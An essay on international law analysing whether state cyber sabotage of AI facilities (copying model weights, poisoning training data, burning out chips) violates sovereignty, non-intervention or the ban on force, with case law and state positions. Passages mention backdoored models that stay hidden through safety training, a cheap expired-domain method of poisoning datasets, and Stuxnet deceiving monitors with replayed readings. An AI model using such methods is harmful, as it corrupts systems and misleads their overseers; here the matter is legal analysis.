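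These cases make it hard to deny that sovereignty is a rule on land, at sea and in the air, but they all involved ships, aircraft or troops, and none involved remote hacking. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a state must prove that the rule covers hacking or that hacking is an exception. The UK government argues in *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) that any prohibition must be clearly established in custom or in a treaty. Brazil, in its contribution to the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), treats the duty to respect sovereignty as already covering computers and finds too little state practice or *opinio juris* to support an exception. Brazil has the better argument on whether the rule applies, since an existing rule normally covers new ways of breaking it, but this doesn't settle how much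 a hacker must do to violate it.

The Pentagon once held something close to Brazil's view. In a 1999 assessment, its general counsel's office said that an unauthorized electronic intrusion might well come to be regarded as a violation of the victim's sovereignty, perhaps even as equivalent to physical trespass. Schmitt and Vihul report signs of a change by 2016. In January 2017 the general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, sent commanders a memorandum that dealt with sovereignty, and the department later restricted its distribution.

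Corn and Taylor worried that a sovereignty rule would hamper spying and operations against terrorists' servers abroad. Schmitt and Vihul answer that every other state could claim the same freedom, including China, whose 2015 counterterrorism law defines terrorism broadly enough to cover some peaceful dissent. Similarly, a government that claimed a right to enter foreign networks and disable AI projects it considered dangerous would have trouble objecting if a rival claimed the same right against its own projects.

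### Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual

Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 provides: "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." The rule does not define a violation, but the manual's experts identified two grounds for finding one: the degree to which an operation infringes the target state's territorial integrity, and interference with, or usurpation of, inherently governmental functions.

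Whether an operation violates territorial integrity depends mainly on its effects. The experts agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage, since the same damage by soldiers or bombs would. They agreed that this also applies to operations that stop equipment from working until someone physically repairs it, for instance by replacing hard drives. Schmitt and Vihul give the example of a server park, which stops working whether an attacker blows it up or permanently disables its systems from abroad.

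Below that level the experts could not agree. Some would have counted an attack that forces the victim to reinstall an operating system. The experts also disagreed about altering or deleting data without affecting how a system works, planting malicious software, installing a backdoor, and temporarily taking a system offline. In the manual, they deliberately left these cases for states to settle.

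Sabotaging a cooling system could fall on either side of this line. If the chips burn out, all the experts would agree that State A has violated State B's sovereignty, because it has caused physical damage. But if the processors shut themselves down in time and the site restarts the next morning, State A has caused only a temporary loss of functionality. The company may have lost a day of expensive training, but that cost doesn't count under the experts' test, which is based on what happened to the equipment.

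An operation that interferes with or usurps another state's governmental functions can violate its sovereignty without causing damage. This ground comes from the 1928 *Island of Palmas* award, in which the arbitrator Max Huber described sovereignty as a state's exclusive right to exercise the functions of a state within its territory. The manual's examples of interference include disrupting elections, tax collection, social services, diplomacy and key defense activities. Usurpation means doing another government's work without its consent, as when one country's police search a server in another.

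Training a commercial model is not an inherently governmental function, but sabotaging the model could interfere with one if State B's agencies depend on it. If State B's tax authority uses the model to process returns, and sabotage stops the authority from collecting tax, State A has probably violated State B's sovereignty, even without physical damage. Copying the model's weights would not be a violation on this ground, because it would not disrupt tax collection.

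### Why an agent in the building is treated more strictly

If State A sends an agent into State B under a false name to tamper with a data center, the entry itself probably violates State B's sovereignty. The Court has found violations when one state's troops, ships or aircraft entered another's territory without permission, and it did so without asking how much damage they did. An agent acting for State A similarly exercises State A's power on State B's territory. Schmitt and Vihul doubt that customary law makes an exception for spies. They quote the scholar Quincy Wright, who observed in 1962 that spying on foreign soil is accompanied by "a sense of wrong" rather than a sense of right.

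A remote hacker does not cross the border, so the Tallinn experts looked for effects equivalent to a physical intrusion. Most of them therefore objected to an agent copying a file onto a USB drive inside the country, but not to a hacker copying the same file over a network. Terry locates the hacker's act at the server and so treats the two cases alike.

One practical reason to treat network intrusion and physical entry differently is that ordinary internet traffic passes through many countries without anyone planning the route, whereas people seldom enter a foreign server hall by accident. The United States told the UN in 2021 that the internet's design may lead to some encroachment on other jurisdictions. This argument is less persuasive for deliberate break-ins, because hackers who steal model weights choose their targets as carefully as burglars do.

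The case law also complicates the effects test. In 2015 the Court rejected Nicaragua's claim that Costa Rica had violated its territory by building a road that sent sediment into a Nicaraguan river. As Japan's 2021 contribution notes, the claim failed because nothing showed that Costa Rica had exercised authority on Nicaraguan territory. This suggests that harmful effects across a border are not always enough, and that the state must have acted inside the other's territory. Terry can argue that hackers do act inside the target state's territory, but the Tallinn experts have to explain why burning out chips would violate sovereignty when sending sediment into a river did not.

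### What governments have said

Britain repeated in its 2021 statement that sovereignty does not by itself provide a clear enough basis for a further prohibition on cyber conduct, but added that states' differences on this point should not stop them from agreeing that a particular act was unlawful. Attorney General Braverman took the same position in *International Law in Future Frontiers* in 2022 and relied instead on a broad reading of non-intervention. She also described routine information-gathering as legitimate, which would make it hard for Britain to complain about copied model weights.

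The American position of 2021 is less definite. The United States says that there is no absolute ban on remote operations, and that this is clearest when they have trivial effects or none. It also says that some operations could be unlawful even if they are neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention. That seems to leave room for a sovereignty rule, but the United States doesn't name one or say at what point an operation would violate it.

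Japan treats sovereignty as a rule, and said in its 2021 contribution that causing physical damage or loss of functionality to critical infrastructure, such as medical institutions, may violate it. Japan offers this as one case and does not say that lesser intrusions are lawful, although writers often cite it as an effects test. Norway, in its 2021 position in CCDCOE's collection, also treats sovereignty as a rule and judges each operation by its nature, scale and consequences.

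Other governments set the threshold for a violation of sovereignty much lower. France's Ministry of Defense published its views in September 2019, and *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) places France among the leaders of a group that regards any unauthorized access as a violation. Brazil says that intercepting another state's telecommunications breaches sovereignty, but says only that other operations against foreign information systems "might" do so.

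The clearest text is the *Common African Position on the Application of International Law* (2024), which the Peace and Security Council of the African Union, an organization of 55 member states, unanimously adopted on January 29, 2024. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) quotes the central passage, under which "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure in a foreign state's territory is unlawful. The position also forbids a state from enforcing its own law on foreign territory in response to a cyberattack launched from there, even if the enforcement does no harm.

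In April 2024, Austria published a paper that treats industrial espionage against a chip manufacturer as a breach of sovereignty, even if it causes no damage. A commentary on Just Security points out that Austria does not explain the limits of this position. The same reasoning would seem to cover breaking into an AI developer's network to steal secrets.

China and Russia often invoke sovereignty, but this does not establish which intrusions they would consider violations of it. Russia's contribution to the 2021 compendium affirms territorial integrity and non-interference, warns against automatically applying existing law to computers, and calls for a binding UN convention, but it sets no threshold for a violation. China did not contribute, though Xi Jinping had said in 2015 that no state should engage in or support cyber activities that undermine another's national security. Kurosaki describes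 the Chinese concept of cyber sovereignty as mainly a claim to control networks at home. American and British authorities have blamed Russia for breaking into the software company SolarWinds, and US officials suspected China of taking millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. Russia and China denied involvement.

States can now argue about this in the UN's Global Mechanism on information technology and security, which began work in 2026 after the earlier working group ended. According to Kurosaki, the United States opposed giving the mechanism a separate group on international law. Russia had asked for one in the earlier working group, but it wanted to write new rules, which Austria and many Western governments consider unnecessary.

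### Copied weights, poisoned data and disabled cooling

The table applies these positions to three of State A's options, assuming that its hackers work remotely and enter the company's network without permission.

| Position on sovereignty | Copied weights | Poisoned training data | Cooling disabled until chips burn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access is a violation (African Union; France, as Kurosaki reads it) | Violation | Violation | Violation |
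| Damage or loss of functionality is needed (Tallinn experts; Japan's example) | Probably no violation | Disputed | Violation |
| No absolute ban, threshold unstated (United States) | Probably no violation | Unclear | Possibly unlawful |
| No separate cyber rule (United Kingdom) | No violation | No violation | No violation of sovereignty, but possibly of a graver rule |

Austria would probably agree with the African Union that copying model weights violates sovereignty, if it treats an AI developer like a chip maker. The British position on sabotaging cooling systems is less permissive than it seems, because burning out chips could still count as coercion or a use of force.

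Poisoned data is the hardest case under an effects test. A defender of that test could argue that a model with a hidden flaw lost functionality as soon as it was poisoned. Kurosaki accepts that this is arguable but thinks it would rarely help the victim. Such a model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and standard safety training may not remove the flaw and may even hide it, so State B might have no proof of harm for months or years.

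Kurosaki concludes that a ban on unauthorized access fits better because the violation occurs at the break-in, so nobody has to wait for the model to fail. He is right about the case in the table, but some poisoning requires no break-in. He cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. The researchers' method was buying expired web domains that the datasets still pointed to, so that developers would download whatever the new owner put there. State A could do this without ever entering a computer in State B. A ban on unauthorized access would not cover this, but an effects test might if the finished model stopped working.

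### Kurosaki's paradox

Kurosaki argues that governments face a trade-off between protecting their own AI and keeping the latitude to enter other people's networks. Britain and the United States have resisted a strict sovereignty rule, which preserves that latitude for their intelligence agencies. But they now regard AI as a strategic asset, and the same legal positions leave them without a clear basis for calling the theft of model weights unlawful.

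He supports this with a series of policy documents. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced model weights on national security grounds, although the US government rescinded the underlying rule in May 2025. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, which now has 24 signatories. In June 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to prioritize the defense of AI systems. None of these documents identifies the rule of international law that a foreign thief would break.

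Kurosaki gives the allied example of a trial that Britain hosted in April 2023 under AUKUS, its security partnership with Australia and the United States. The three countries connected their drones and retrained the AI models in flight. He argues that if a rival had stolen or poisoned the training data, Britain could not have called the intrusion a breach of sovereignty, and so could not have justified countermeasures on that ground. It could still have imposed sanctions or expelled diplomats, which need no prior violation.

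The inconsistency Kurosaki describes is real, but it predates AI. After the personnel records of more than 21 million people were stolen in 2015, a former director of the CIA and NSA called the operation "honorable espionage work". He accepted that others could do to the United States what his own agencies did to them. Kurosaki thinks that attitude is harder to maintain for model weights, because they are a capability and not just information about one. But the developer keeps its own copy after a theft, and a government could still reasonably decide that reading its rivals' secrets is worth the risk of losing some of its own. Kurosaki urges Washington to stop putting off the choice, but does not urge it to adopt the strict rule.

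### Whether custom is moving toward a ban on unauthorized access

Kurosaki writes that customary law appears to be moving toward the strict view, and that it is increasingly difficult to describe that view as anything but the emerging customary rule. Chatham House (2019) had expected only that a specific understanding of sovereignty in cyberspace might emerge in due course. The African Union and Austria have since moved the debate, and Terry considers it very difficult to maintain, after the African Union's statement, that harmless spying is lawful.

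Customary law also requires matching state practice, but the states with the most capable intelligence services continue to enter foreign networks. Kurosaki responds by citing the Nicaragua judgment, under which a breach that a state denies does not weaken the rule. That reasoning works for a rule that already exists, but the dispute here is over whether a ban on all unauthorized access exists. A Russian or Chinese denial can't show that either state accepts such a ban, because a government may deny a break-in simply to avoid embarrassment or sanctions.

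State opinion is also less one-sided than the African Union's 55 members might suggest. By Kurosaki's own account, most Western and like-minded states still require harmful effects or interference with governmental functions for a violation of sovereignty. EU Cyber Direct's *European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* found that only 13 of the EU's 27 members had published national positions by April 2024. Customary law also gives particular weight to states whose interests a rule especially affects, which here include both frequent victims and frequent intruders, and the two groups overlap.

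The AI policies are also weak evidence. Export controls restrict what a government's own companies may sell abroad. They show that officials value the weights, as they valued the atomic secrets that Soviet agents stole, but not that officials consider the theft a breach of international law. Kurosaki concedes that domestic legislation is not *opinio juris* and relies instead on the reasons governments give for it. It would be better evidence if a state whose AI developer had its weights stolen publicly accused the thief of violating its sovereignty, and other states agreed.

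Even if the strict rule did become customary law, it might not bind every state. A state that openly and consistently objects while a rule is forming can remain outside it, and Britain's statements of 2018, 2021 and 2022 look like such an objection. The American text is noncommittal, so it would be harder to present as one. For now, the strict view has clearly gained supporters, but State B could not count on a court to apply it against a state that rejects it.

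### When the data center belongs to a foreign company

Sovereignty belongs to states, so State B can complain about an attack on a private data center in its territory even if the government has no stake in the company. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea, destroyed about three-quarters of the computers and servers at the studio's main operations. Schmitt and Vihul consider it a violation of American sovereignty, provided a state was responsible. Although Sony Pictures is a private company with a Japanese parent, the wronged state was the United States because the computers were there.

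Physical sabotage can also violate a state's sovereignty. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor. The UN secretary-general ruled the next year that France should apologize to New Zealand and pay it $7 million. Greenpeace obtained separate compensation for its ship.

If State A's hackers burn out the chips in an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates, they violate the UAE's sovereignty. The owner is American, and the model running there may be too, but neither fact makes the building American territory. The US government accepted in a 2021 statement that internet infrastructure is generally subject to the jurisdiction of the state where it is located. An American agency that broke into the same servers without the UAE's permission would also violate the UAE's sovereignty, at least in the African Union's view.

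The United States might try to bring its own claim. States can sometimes claim for wrongs done to their companies, but a company normally has the nationality of the state where it was incorporated. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice would not let Belgium claim for Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. The United States would face the same obstacle if a subsidiary incorporated in the UAE owns the data center. It would also have to identify a duty that State A owed to the United States or its company, since the duty to respect Emirati territory is owed to the UAE.

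A better American argument would rely on governmental functions. If the Pentagon ran an important defense system on those servers and the attack disabled it, the United States could say that State A had interfered with its government, not just with an American company's property. The argument is plausible because that part of Rule 4 protects what a government does, but the cases on sovereignty mostly concern acts on the complaining state's own soil. The argument would not cover an attack on an ordinary commercial model.

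This leaves an American AI company dependent on its host government. The UAE may not want to accuse a powerful neighbor, just as it named nobody after the cyberattacks it reported in August 2026. It could also let State A's agents into the data center. If that consent were valid, the entry would not violate Emirati sovereignty even if Amazon objected, and Amazon would have to seek a remedy under its contracts, Emirati law or an investment treaty.

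## Non-intervention and when sabotage counts as coercion

No state disputes the rule of non-intervention, which bans coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself. The rule matters most to lawyers who doubt that a sovereignty rule exists for cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a training case about cyber operations against vaccine research, refers those lawyers to its analysis of intervention and force instead.

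States have never agreed on what counts as coercion. This is a particular problem for AI facilities because most sabotage is secret, and a government that blames its own engineers for a failed training run can hardly feel pressure from another state.

### The Nicaragua test

The International Court of Justice set out the test for unlawful intervention in paragraph 205 of its 1986 judgment on American support for the Nicaraguan rebels. An intervention is unlawful if it concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses "methods of coercion in regard to such choices". The Court called coercion the "very essence" of a prohibited intervention but did not define coercion.

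In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice found that arming and training the rebels was both a use of force and an intervention, while giving them money was only an intervention. The United States had also suspended aid to Nicaragua, cut its imports of Nicaraguan sugar and imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not regard these economic measures as a breach of the non-intervention rule, though it gave no reasons. A government that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival can rely on that finding, even if the refusal slows the rival's AI program more than sabotage would.

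Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the ban on intervention to cyber operations. The manual's experts described coercion as "an affirmative act designed to deprive another State of its freedom of choice". Most of them thought that the acting state must intend to coerce, but that the victim need not know of the coercion. If they were right about the victim, secret sabotage can still violate the rule.

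### Whether AI is a matter for the state to decide

AI policy clearly meets the first element. A state may decide freely wherever international law leaves it some discretion, and no treaty limits the capability of the models a state may build or allow others to build, so State B can subsidize, tax or ban AI. The first Trump administration likewise tried to influence a choice that belonged to other governments when it pressed them to keep the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks, though whether that pressure was coercive is a separate question.

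A state-run AI program is also protected, and the case is especially strong if the program is military. In the 1986 judgment the Court said no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. The Court left this choice to each state even though armaments endanger other countries, which weakens any objection by State A that superintelligence can't be State B's private business because it could endanger everyone. American officials had sometimes cited a country's level of armaments as a reason for intervening there, but the Court treated those remarks as statements of policy, not as claims of a legal right.

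The non-intervention rule is harder to apply to private research because the rule protects states, not companies. State B's decision to let a company train a model is protected, but whether the model works is normally the company's concern. If State A sabotages the company to help a competitor, it probably hasn't intervened in State B's affairs, though it may have broken other rules. The sabotage might count as intervention if State B has made the company central to its defense or industrial policy, or if State A is using the damage to pressure State B's government.

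### Pressure and control

On one reading, coercion is pressure meant to change a government's decision. The Netherlands has described it in roughly these terms, as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily. State A makes a demand and threatens harm if State B refuses, or inflicts the harm until State B gives in. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia and its allies cut transport and trade links with Qatar and presented it with thirteen demands, including the closure of the Al Jazeera television network.

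Pressure can count as coercion even if it fails. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that requiring success would penalize states with good defenses, because a state that withstood the pressure could not complain of it. How much harm State A must threaten is less settled. Some lawyers would count little beyond force and support for rebels. Others would count any harm that is itself unlawful, and still others would count any sufficiently severe harm, even if lawful. They disagree mainly because of economic sanctions, which many governments use and regard as legal.

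Secret sabotage is usually not coercion under the pressure reading, because State B cannot give in to a demand it never received. Stuxnet came with no demand, and Iran's engineers apparently did not know at first why their centrifuges were failing. Stuxnet is a poor precedent for AI because the UN Security Council had required Iran since 2006 to suspend uranium enrichment, so enrichment was arguably not a matter Iran could decide freely. No comparable obligation applies to training AI models.

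Under the other reading, coercion means depriving a state of control over a matter reserved to it. The standard example is election rigging. Hackers who secretly change the vote count make no demand, and the victim may never find out, yet the governments that have published views agree that at least some election interference is unlawful intervention. The pressure reading cannot explain that agreement. It also fits poorly with the Nicaragua judgment, in which the Court did not require proof of a particular demand to find that funding the rebels was an intervention. Australia and New Zealand both define coercion partly as loss of control.

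The control reading can cover secret sabotage, but it needs limits because nearly all successful sabotage deprives someone of control over something. One limit is that the matter must belong to the state. Another is intent, which Germany and New Zealand both require, though New Zealand accepts that intent may sometimes be inferred from an operation's effects. If State A poisons data to damage a commercial chatbot and State B's army happens to train a model on the same data, State A has harmed a military program without intending to take control of it.

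The control reading might treat refusing to sell AI chips differently from selling sabotaged ones. Help Net Security describes tampering with the supply of AI chips as another way to degrade a rival's program. If State A refuses to sell chips, State B knows about the refusal and can look for another supplier. If State A sells chips that it has secretly designed to fail, State B unknowingly uses equipment that defeats its own policy. The refusal could do more economic damage, but it is only a choice about State A's own trade.

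Persuasion is not coercion on either reading. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on covert operators who worked on Beijing's behalf to influence the American debate about AI and technology policy. Data centers were already controversial, and politicians in both parties had proposed limits on them. The campaign was deceptive because the operators hid who they were, but American legislators could still vote as they liked. Blackmailing the legislators or altering the count in a local referendum on a data center would be different.

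### Britain's examples from 2022

In a 2022 speech, the British attorney general tried to specify which cyber operations are coercive. According to Lawfare, the government worried that rejecting a sovereignty rule left Britain exposed to a range of hostile operations, and a broader reading of non-intervention would cover more of them.

Braverman accepted that forcing a state to act differently is coercion, and gave the example of hackers delaying an election. She also adopted a version of the control reading, under which an operation can be coercive even if nobody can identify a specific act the victim had to perform or give up. She conceded that the boundaries of coercion were not yet settled and said an operation's scale and effect would matter.

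Her examples came from four sectors: energy, essential medical care, economic stability and democratic processes. They included shutting down hospital computers, stopping power plants, disrupting the supply of vaccines and preventing voter registration. She did not mention AI research, but said her list was not exhaustive.

Some attacks on AI facilities would still fit her examples. If State A disabled a power station to stop a training run and also cut off electricity to homes and schools, the attack would closely match her energy examples. Poisoning a model that banks throughout State B use to approve loans could disrupt "systems which support lending, saving and insurance across the economy". Ruining an experimental model that nobody uses yet is much further from what she described.

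Lawfare's *A Frontier Without Direction?* argued that Britain had missed an opportunity to clarify its position on non-intervention. That criticism applies to AI, because Braverman's speech mostly lists attacks on services people need every day and gives little guidance on attacks against a capability a state hopes to have later. Britain may have had reason to stay vague, since any broad definition of coercion would restrict not only its adversaries but also its own National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations and which Braverman defended.

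### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging China's AI

*“Attacking” Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023) considers whether the United States could lawfully impede China's AI development by corrupting the data it depends on. Gary Corn is the former Cyber Command lawyer who argued that sovereignty is not a rule in itself, and Jensen was a member of both groups of Tallinn experts.

They summarized their argument in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. China's huge data collection gives it an advantage in training AI, but the data can be poisoned. They first asked whether China's AI research would give the United States a legal justification for acting against it. They thought it extremely unlikely that the research amounted to an armed attack or a use of force, and in most cases it would not be an intervention either. That rules out self-defense and makes countermeasures hard to justify,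 so an American operation would generally have to be lawful without relying on either.

They next concluded that poisoning data was unlikely to amount to a use of force. On non-intervention, they thought that coercion depends mainly on the intended outcome, so the operation might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of "some protected prerogative". They did not regard the corruption of the data as decisive. Whether the data is public or private, they said, may help to show whether the matter is reserved to the state, but has little to do with coercion.

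Corn and Jensen concluded that, as with espionage, no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and that carefully designed operations could impede China's progress without breaking international law. They cautioned that lawyers would have to judge each operation separately, with very little state practice to guide them, and that the result could depend on where the data came from and how valuable it was at that stage of development. They also said they were not advocating such operations.

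States have long used sabotage in peacetime. In 1916 German agents blew up an American munitions depot at Black Tom in New York harbor, and in the early 1980s the United States is said to have let the Soviet Union obtain software that later wrecked a pipeline. These cases show that states commit sabotage, but not that they regard it as lawful. The United States pursued claims against Germany over Black Tom for years, and in 1939 a claims commission held Germany responsible, although Germany's duty to pay came from a treaty made after the war.

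Their conclusion is more vulnerable under the control reading than it first appears. By referring to a protected prerogative, they already accept part of that reading, and building a military AI system is very plausibly such a prerogative. They could answer that impeding a program is not the same as controlling it, since China could still choose its goals, hire more engineers and train again. That answer is good if the sabotage delays China by a few weeks, but poor if the United States ruins every serious attempt, because China would then have an AI policy that it could not carry out.

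Narrowly targeting an operation spares hospitals and other bystanders and may keep it below the threshold of force, but it can also make coercive intent easier to infer. A tool that affects only the defense ministry's model suggests more strongly that the attacker meant to deprive the ministry of that model. A less precise operation could cause more damage and leave more doubt about its purpose.

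Another objection is that the argument leaves out sovereignty. The chapter's abstract lists sovereignty among its subjects, but the Lieber summary concludes that suitable operations "would not otherwise be barred by international law" without discussing it. Under the African Union's view of sovereignty, breaking into a Chinese server to alter the data would be unlawful even if it coerced nobody.

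Corn's view of sovereignty would avoid this problem. Jensen's position is more awkward because the Tallinn experts treated sovereignty as a rule but did not settle whether altering data violates it. The conclusion is therefore secure only for states that reject a sovereignty rule. For states that prohibit any unauthorized access, it fails unless the saboteur can poison the data without breaking in.

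### One poisoning in two versions

Suppose State B's defense ministry pays for a model to help its air defenses identify aircraft. State A wants the program to end and secretly adds corrupted examples to the training data. The finished model confuses military and civilian aircraft often enough to be useless, and the ministry has lost eight months.

In one version, State A says nothing, and the ministry blames its engineers and starts again. State A has applied no pressure, so this is not coercion on the pressure reading. On the control reading, State B has a reasonable claim because the program is a protected matter and State A deliberately made it fail. State A's best defense is that it caused a delay and left the ministry to decide whether to continue.

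That defense weakens if the ministry cancels the program because it wrongly believes that the method cannot work. State A has obtained the result it wanted by corrupting the evidence on which State B decided. Nobody forced the ministry to cancel, which supports calling this deception rather than coercion. But hackers who rig an election also deceive the public about the result, and states condemn that as intervention. The comparison is not exact, because a false vote count replaces the voters' decision, while a bad model only misleads the officials making theirs. A court that adopted the control reading could reasonably find an intervention here, but no court has decided such a case.

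In the other version, State A sabotages the data in the same way, then privately tells the ministry that it caused the failure and will ruin the next model too unless the program stops. This satisfies the pressure reading much more easily, since State A has linked harm to a demand about State B's defense policy. The message also provides the evidence of intent that was missing before. Even if State B refuses and its next model works perfectly, State A has attempted to coerce it, which is enough on Krass's argument.

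State A's threat could frighten the ministry into stopping even if it were a bluff, for example if the first model failed because of an ordinary software error and State A falsely took credit. Lawyers could still disagree about whether the threat was serious enough to count as coercion. Those who think that poisoning violates sovereignty could point to a threat of unlawful harm, while others would ask how severe the loss would be. A threat to end a major defense program would probably qualify, but a threat to delay a minor experiment by a week probably would not.

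The silent version may do more damage, since State B does not know to check its data, but the version with the message is easier to condemn. This is a problem for the strategy of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because "stop the project or we will sabotage it" is a demand backed by harm. A warning addressed to no particular state would be harder to classify as coercion than an ultimatum to one government about one project.

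Who receives the demand also matters. If State A poisons a private company's model and tells only the company to stop, it may be coercing the company without coercing State B. If it instead tells State B's government to shut the company down, it is demanding a change in government policy and using the company's losses to pressure the government.

A treaty could change the result in both versions. If State B had validly agreed not to build such a model, it would no longer be free to decide whether to build one, so sabotage aimed only at stopping the violation would arguably not be a prohibited intervention. The sabotage could still violate State B's sovereignty or another rule, in which case State A would need a separate legal justification.

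## When sabotage becomes a use of force

State A can break the rule of non-intervention without damaging any machines, because coercion does not require damage. If its hackers do wreck machines, State B may have a more serious complaint, that State A illegally used force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and customary law both forbid a state to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. CCDCOE's *Use of force* lists three exceptions: consent by the state where the force takes place, authorization by the UN Security Council, and self-defense.

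The Charter does not define force. Most lawyers take it to mean armed force, partly because the drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal in 1945 to include economic coercion. On that reading, an embargo that bankrupts every AI company in State B is not force. But the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the ban covers any use of force, whatever the weapon, so an attack using malicious software can qualify.

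### Scale and effects

To decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force, most governments that have addressed the question compare its effects with those of conventional weapons. Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. The phrase "scale and effects" comes from the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, which used it to identify armed attacks, which are graver than other uses of force. The Dutch government argued in 2019 that there was no reason not to apply the same test to uses of force in general.

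Physical harm is the clear case. The manual's first edition, as The Washington Times (2013) quoted it, described acts that injure people or damage objects as "unambiguously uses of force". For less obvious cases, the experts listed eight factors that states would probably consider:

- Severity: how much harm the operation does. This factor matters most.
- Immediacy: how soon the harm follows. Slow harm leaves time to negotiate.
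- Directness: how short the chain of causes is between the operation and the harm.
- Invasiveness: how deeply the operation penetrates systems that the target meant to protect.
- Measurability: how easily the victim can identify and count the harm.
- Military character: how closely the operation is connected with armed forces or military activity.
- State involvement: how close the state's link to the operation is. The closer the link, the likelier other states are to call the operation force, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).
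- Presumptive legality: whether the act is of a kind that the law on force generally allows, such as propaganda, spying or economic pressure.

The factors help lawyers predict how states will react, but they are not legal criteria, as the Dutch government noted when it endorsed them. Some also matter much more than others. Copying model weights over a network is immediate, direct and highly invasive, and a state might do it openly through its own intelligence service. Yet hardly anyone would call it a use of force, because it breaks nothing and the law has long tolerated spying.

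Lawyers disagree about how much physical harm makes sabotage a use of force. *Cyber Warfare*, a chapter in a textbook on the law of cyberspace, requires catastrophic physical damage. The United States speaks of "significant destruction", and the Tallinn experts require even less. Britain's reaction to the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury counts against the chapter's view. The attack had injured three people when Prime Minister Theresa May called it an unlawful use of force by Russia.

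The ban on threats depends on the same threshold. In its 2021 position, Japan describes a threat as a state's signal that it will use force unless another state accepts its demands. Threatening to burn out a state's chips unless it stops training would fit that description if burning them out would be a use of force. Threatening to copy its model weights would not, because copying is not a use of force.

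### Force and armed attack

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defense only after an armed attack, although many governments say it may also do so when an attack is imminent. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only "the most grave forms" of force count as armed attacks. If State A's sabotage of a facility in State B is a use of force but falls short of an armed attack, State A has violated the Charter, but State B still may not respond with force, such as a missile strike.

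The United States rejects the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defense potentially applies against any illegal use of force. In its 2021 position, the United States accordingly applies a single test to "use of force / armed attack". It worries that an enemy could otherwise carry out repeated small attacks without risking a forcible response. Finland argues, by contrast, that states should preserve the distinction because the UN Charter exists to prevent escalation. France adds that force with limited or reversible effects may not be an armed attack.

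The American view could also justify force against the United States. If American hackers burned out a few racks of chips in China, China could respond with force under that view, provided the response was necessary and proportionate.

The gap between a use of force and an armed attack may be narrower than the Nicaragua judgment suggests. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defense. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a training case about a power grid, treats a lack of destruction as a strong reason not to find an armed attack. Some of the Tallinn experts disagreed where the effects on critical infrastructure were severe.

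### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet is the best-known test of these rules, and its target was also a strategic technology program. It attacked the controllers that ran centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed and can break if the speed is wrong. *Was Stuxnet an Act of War?* (Fidler, 2011) describes how the software exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows, used two stolen digital certificates to look legitimate, and reached isolated systems on removable drives. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while replaying recordings of normal readings, so the monitoring systems showed nothing wrong. Stuxnet began spreading in 2009, and its makers released three versions before experts discovered it in 2010.

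Stuxnet reportedly damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program are less reliable. Salon's *Stuxnet attack was "act of force," say NATO researchers* (2013) put the delay at three years, which seems high because Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010.

Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011) argued that Stuxnet was more than espionage because it disrupted the plant, and leaned toward calling it force. Fidler considered the means, effects, gravity, duration, intent and context, and found a plausible case for both force and an armed attack. The Tallinn experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force but disagreed on whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack, according to their leader, Michael Schmitt, cited in Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an “Act of Force”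 Against Iran* (2013).

No state has formally agreed with them. Brazil observed in 2021 that no government was generally understood to have claimed that any cyberattack violated the ban on force, and Corn and Jensen later made the same point about Stuxnet. Iran did not make the claim either, although it often accuses the United States and Israel, the two states usually suspected of that attack, of wrongdoing.

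Fidler read this silence as acquiescence. He thought that states, especially the big cyber powers, wanted a higher threshold for cyber operations than for bombs so that they could keep conducting such operations. By his account, Estonia argued in 2007 that a flood of internet traffic against its systems was an armed attack, but its NATO allies disagreed. Stuxnet did far more physical damage, yet not even Iran, the victim, called it an armed attack.

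His prediction has not held up well for destructive operations. In 2012 the United States said that a cyberattack should count as a use of force if it causes the kind of physical damage a bomb would. Israel said in 2020 that hacking a railway to make trains collide could be a use of force. Under either government's test, destroying 1,000 centrifuges could easily qualify.

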